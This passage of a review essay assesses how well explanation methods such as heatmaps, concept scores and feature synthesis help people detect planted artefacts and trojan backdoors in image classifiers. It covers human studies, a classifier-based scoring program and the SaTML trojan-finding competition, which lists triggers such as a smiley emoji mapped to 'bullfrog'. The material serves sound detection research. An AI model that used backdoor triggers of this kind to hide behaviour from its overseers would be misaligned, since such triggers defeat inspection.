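These figures all assume that somebody happens to inspect an image containing the artefact. To represent a user who doesn't know about it, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on clean images, and judged that the maps did not reliably reveal the problem. The maps' similarity was 0.37 for the plain gradient on hand X-rays. This number is hard to interpret without the similarity between two normal networks that started from different random weights, since their maps would also differ.

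Concept scores detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but only when the user thought to test for those cues. If the user tested only parts of the hand, the scores were much the same for both networks. The scores did not reliably detect blur even when the user tested for it. Training-image rankings also relied on the user. They returned training images with tags when given a tagged X-ray, but the user had to choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the results had in common.

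Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only some participants about possible artefacts. Participants said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Classifier and instructions | SmoothGrad | Concept scores | Training images | Predictions only |
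|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no warning | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Normal, warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Relies on artefact, no warning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Relies on artefact, warning | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, the median rating with SmoothGrad and with concept scores still fell from 4 for the normal classifier to 3 for the faulty one, so these explanations may have caused some doubt. The rating is an indirect measure, however, because a participant who gave a 4 may have either missed the artefact or seen it and not minded. Sixt and colleagues asked about individual attributes instead, partly because people in their pilot studies judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

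### A program as the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They first criticised the three similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used, which gave pure noise nearly the same scores as ideal heatmaps. On simple drawings with a planted stripe, the noise scored between 0.97 and 1.00, and the ideal heatmaps scored between 0.99 and 1.00.

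They replaced these measures with a program that tries to tell from explanations whether a network relies on a given cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the program on labeled explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations of the other 60. The score is the program's accuracy on this test, where guessing would get 50%. Any kind of explanation can be scored this way, so the results are directly comparable.

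The images were computer-drawn shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the cues were a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the program's accuracy was 72% to 83% on dSprites and at least 98% on 3dshapes. Its accuracy was 68% to 89% with rankings of influential training images, and 57% to 74% with concepts extracted from the network. On 3dshapes, the program identified the faulty networks from heatmaps at least 98% of the time even when the image had no cue and belonged to a class not linked to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues say that these heatmaps show nothing obvious that a person could use.

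The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can contain information that people don't see. But Cardozo's program had a large advantage, because it was trained on 140 networks with known answers for the same cue. A hospital that has bought one classifier has no such set of networks. The program also reports only that a network belongs to the faulty group, without naming the cue, and it may be detecting some other effect of the different training.

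Neither study tested adversarial edits or visual counterfactuals. Of the methods they did test, the plain gradient is the closest to an adversarial edit, since a small L2 perturbation follows it. But most of the edits that people find convincing are large and come from robust classifiers, and Adebayo and colleagues tested only standard networks. They mention a 2021 study by Harshay Shah, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli, who found that the gradients of standard networks often do not reveal the features the networks rely on, while those of adversarially trained networks do. Edits from robust classifiers might therefore do better with planted tags and blurs, and experiments with the same networks and artefacts could test this.

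### Trojans with recognisable triggers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark that is more similar to reading edited images. The benchmark uses trojans, which are faults deliberately planted in a network so that a certain trigger produces a chosen label. Feature synthesis uses the network to compute a picture that produces a chosen output, as Casper's earlier patches with coloured circles did. If the picture resembles the trigger, a person may be able to name the trigger.

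*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a test in which a team planted 12 trojans in a network. The trigger for each was a small patch, a visual style or a naturally occurring object. Crowdworkers then tried to identify the triggers using each of nine methods, and using all nine together. A smiley emoji made the network label photographs "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, a clownfish patch produced "albatross" 93.3% of the time, and the style of a jaguar's coat produced "vizsla", a breed of dog, 98.1% of the time. These rates measure how reliably the network responded to the triggers, not how often people identified them.

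*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* reports that people found triggers better with a combination of methods than with any single one, and that styles were the hardest triggers to find. Casper's group also found that heatmaps often did worse than a simple edge detector at locating triggers, even on images that contained them. A single adversarial attack returns only one of many possible perturbations, so combining attacks with different objectives may also help by showing different parts of a trigger, but it gives the reader more chances to see something that isn't there.

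The competition's organisers added four trojans and kept their triggers, which included a spoon and a carrot, secret until the end. Entrants had to name the triggers from their method's output. This is a stricter test than choosing between two labels, as participants do in many perception studies.

### Correct explanations and understanding

In all of these experiments, a failure could come from a wrong explanation or from a reader who misunderstood a correct one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these two causes by simulating the classifier. They drew wavy lines of 200 points and hid a peak or valley 30 points long in each, among random bumps of about the same size. A peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. A heatmap over the line showed where to look, but not whether there was a peak or a valley there.

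The 200 participants predicted the simulated AI's answers, a task called forward simulation. They practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the answers for 20 more without it. For one group, the heatmap covered the right place, apart from added noise. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it so that 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area overlapped with the peak or valley.

| Overlap with the true feature | Mean prediction accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
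|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants shown correct heatmaps averaged 69%, but some predicted very well while others scored close to 50%. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, nobody got more than 75% right. The difference between full and 85% overlap was too uncertain to interpret, so it is unclear whether small improvements in faithfulness help people.

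Even with correct heatmaps, 31 of 51 participants described a wrong pattern, such as the overall trend of the line, and 6 described none. Some people predicted the classifier's answers accurately and still named the wrong pattern. A person may learn to predict a classifier's answers without being able to say which cue it uses, and this would not show up in a test that measures only predictions.

Participants also rated the quality of the explanations and their own understanding. These ratings correlated with how accurately they predicted the AI only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Users of a real explanation method can't tell whether its explanations are fully correct, so their confidence is poor evidence that they understand the classifier. Surveys that ask whether an edit shows meaningful features have the same problem.

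Baer and colleagues used lines instead of photographs because people can often guess how an AI will classify a photograph without any explanation. An edited photograph might be easier to understand than a heatmap over an unfamiliar curve, but participants could also rely more on what they already know about dogs and cats, and so feel that they understood the classifier when they had only recognised the animal.

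### Planted and learned cues

Planted cues are usually simpler than the features that classifiers learn on their own. A hospital tag has sharp edges, always looks the same and lies apart from the bones. The features that distinguish a cat from a dog overlap on the same animal, vary between photographs and rarely occur separately. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* therefore describes finding trojans as a basic sanity check and says that many real faults may be quite different.

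The experiments suggest that success with planted cues may not carry over to textures or outlines that a classifier has learned. Heatmaps marked tags much better than they marked blur, and people found patches more easily than styles. In the study by Cardozo and colleagues, accuracy with dSprites heatmaps fell from 80% for the square to 72% for noise over the whole image. Performance thus tends to decline as the planted cue becomes less like a separate object. A learned texture or outline is more like the blur or the style than the tag.

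How strongly the cue affects the label also matters. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks in which the artefact changed the label more than 85% of the time. In Two4Two, changing the colour changed the label for only 7% of images, and participants with the grid were barely better than chance at recognising colour as a cue. A photograph classifier may depend slightly on hundreds of such features, in which case an explanation could correctly identify one and still omit nearly everything that determines the label.

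Artificial images may also reveal the cue without any explanation. Sixt and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset of dogs pasted onto bamboo forests, because the pictures look so odd that participants immediately suspect the background. People who find the cue in such images may have noticed the editing and learned little from the explanation.

Poor results usually generalise more easily than good ones. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on Two4Two is unlikely to do well on photographs with overlapping features. This is convincing for heatmaps, which can't separate an animal's colour from its shape when both occupy the same pixels, but less so for methods that depend on an image generator. An autoencoder may be unable to generate a single white pixel in a corner but generate whiskers well, so a poor result on FakeMNIST could understate how well the method would do on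 photographs.

Researchers could narrow the gap by making planted cues gradually more like learned ones. They might put a tag on all the images of one class, then on 80% of them and 20% of the others, then on 60% and 40%, and measure how much the network relies on the tag each time. They could then add a second cue that usually appears with the first but that the network ignores. An explanation method would be most useful for real classifiers if it still helped people find a weak cue without leading them to think the network also used the second one.
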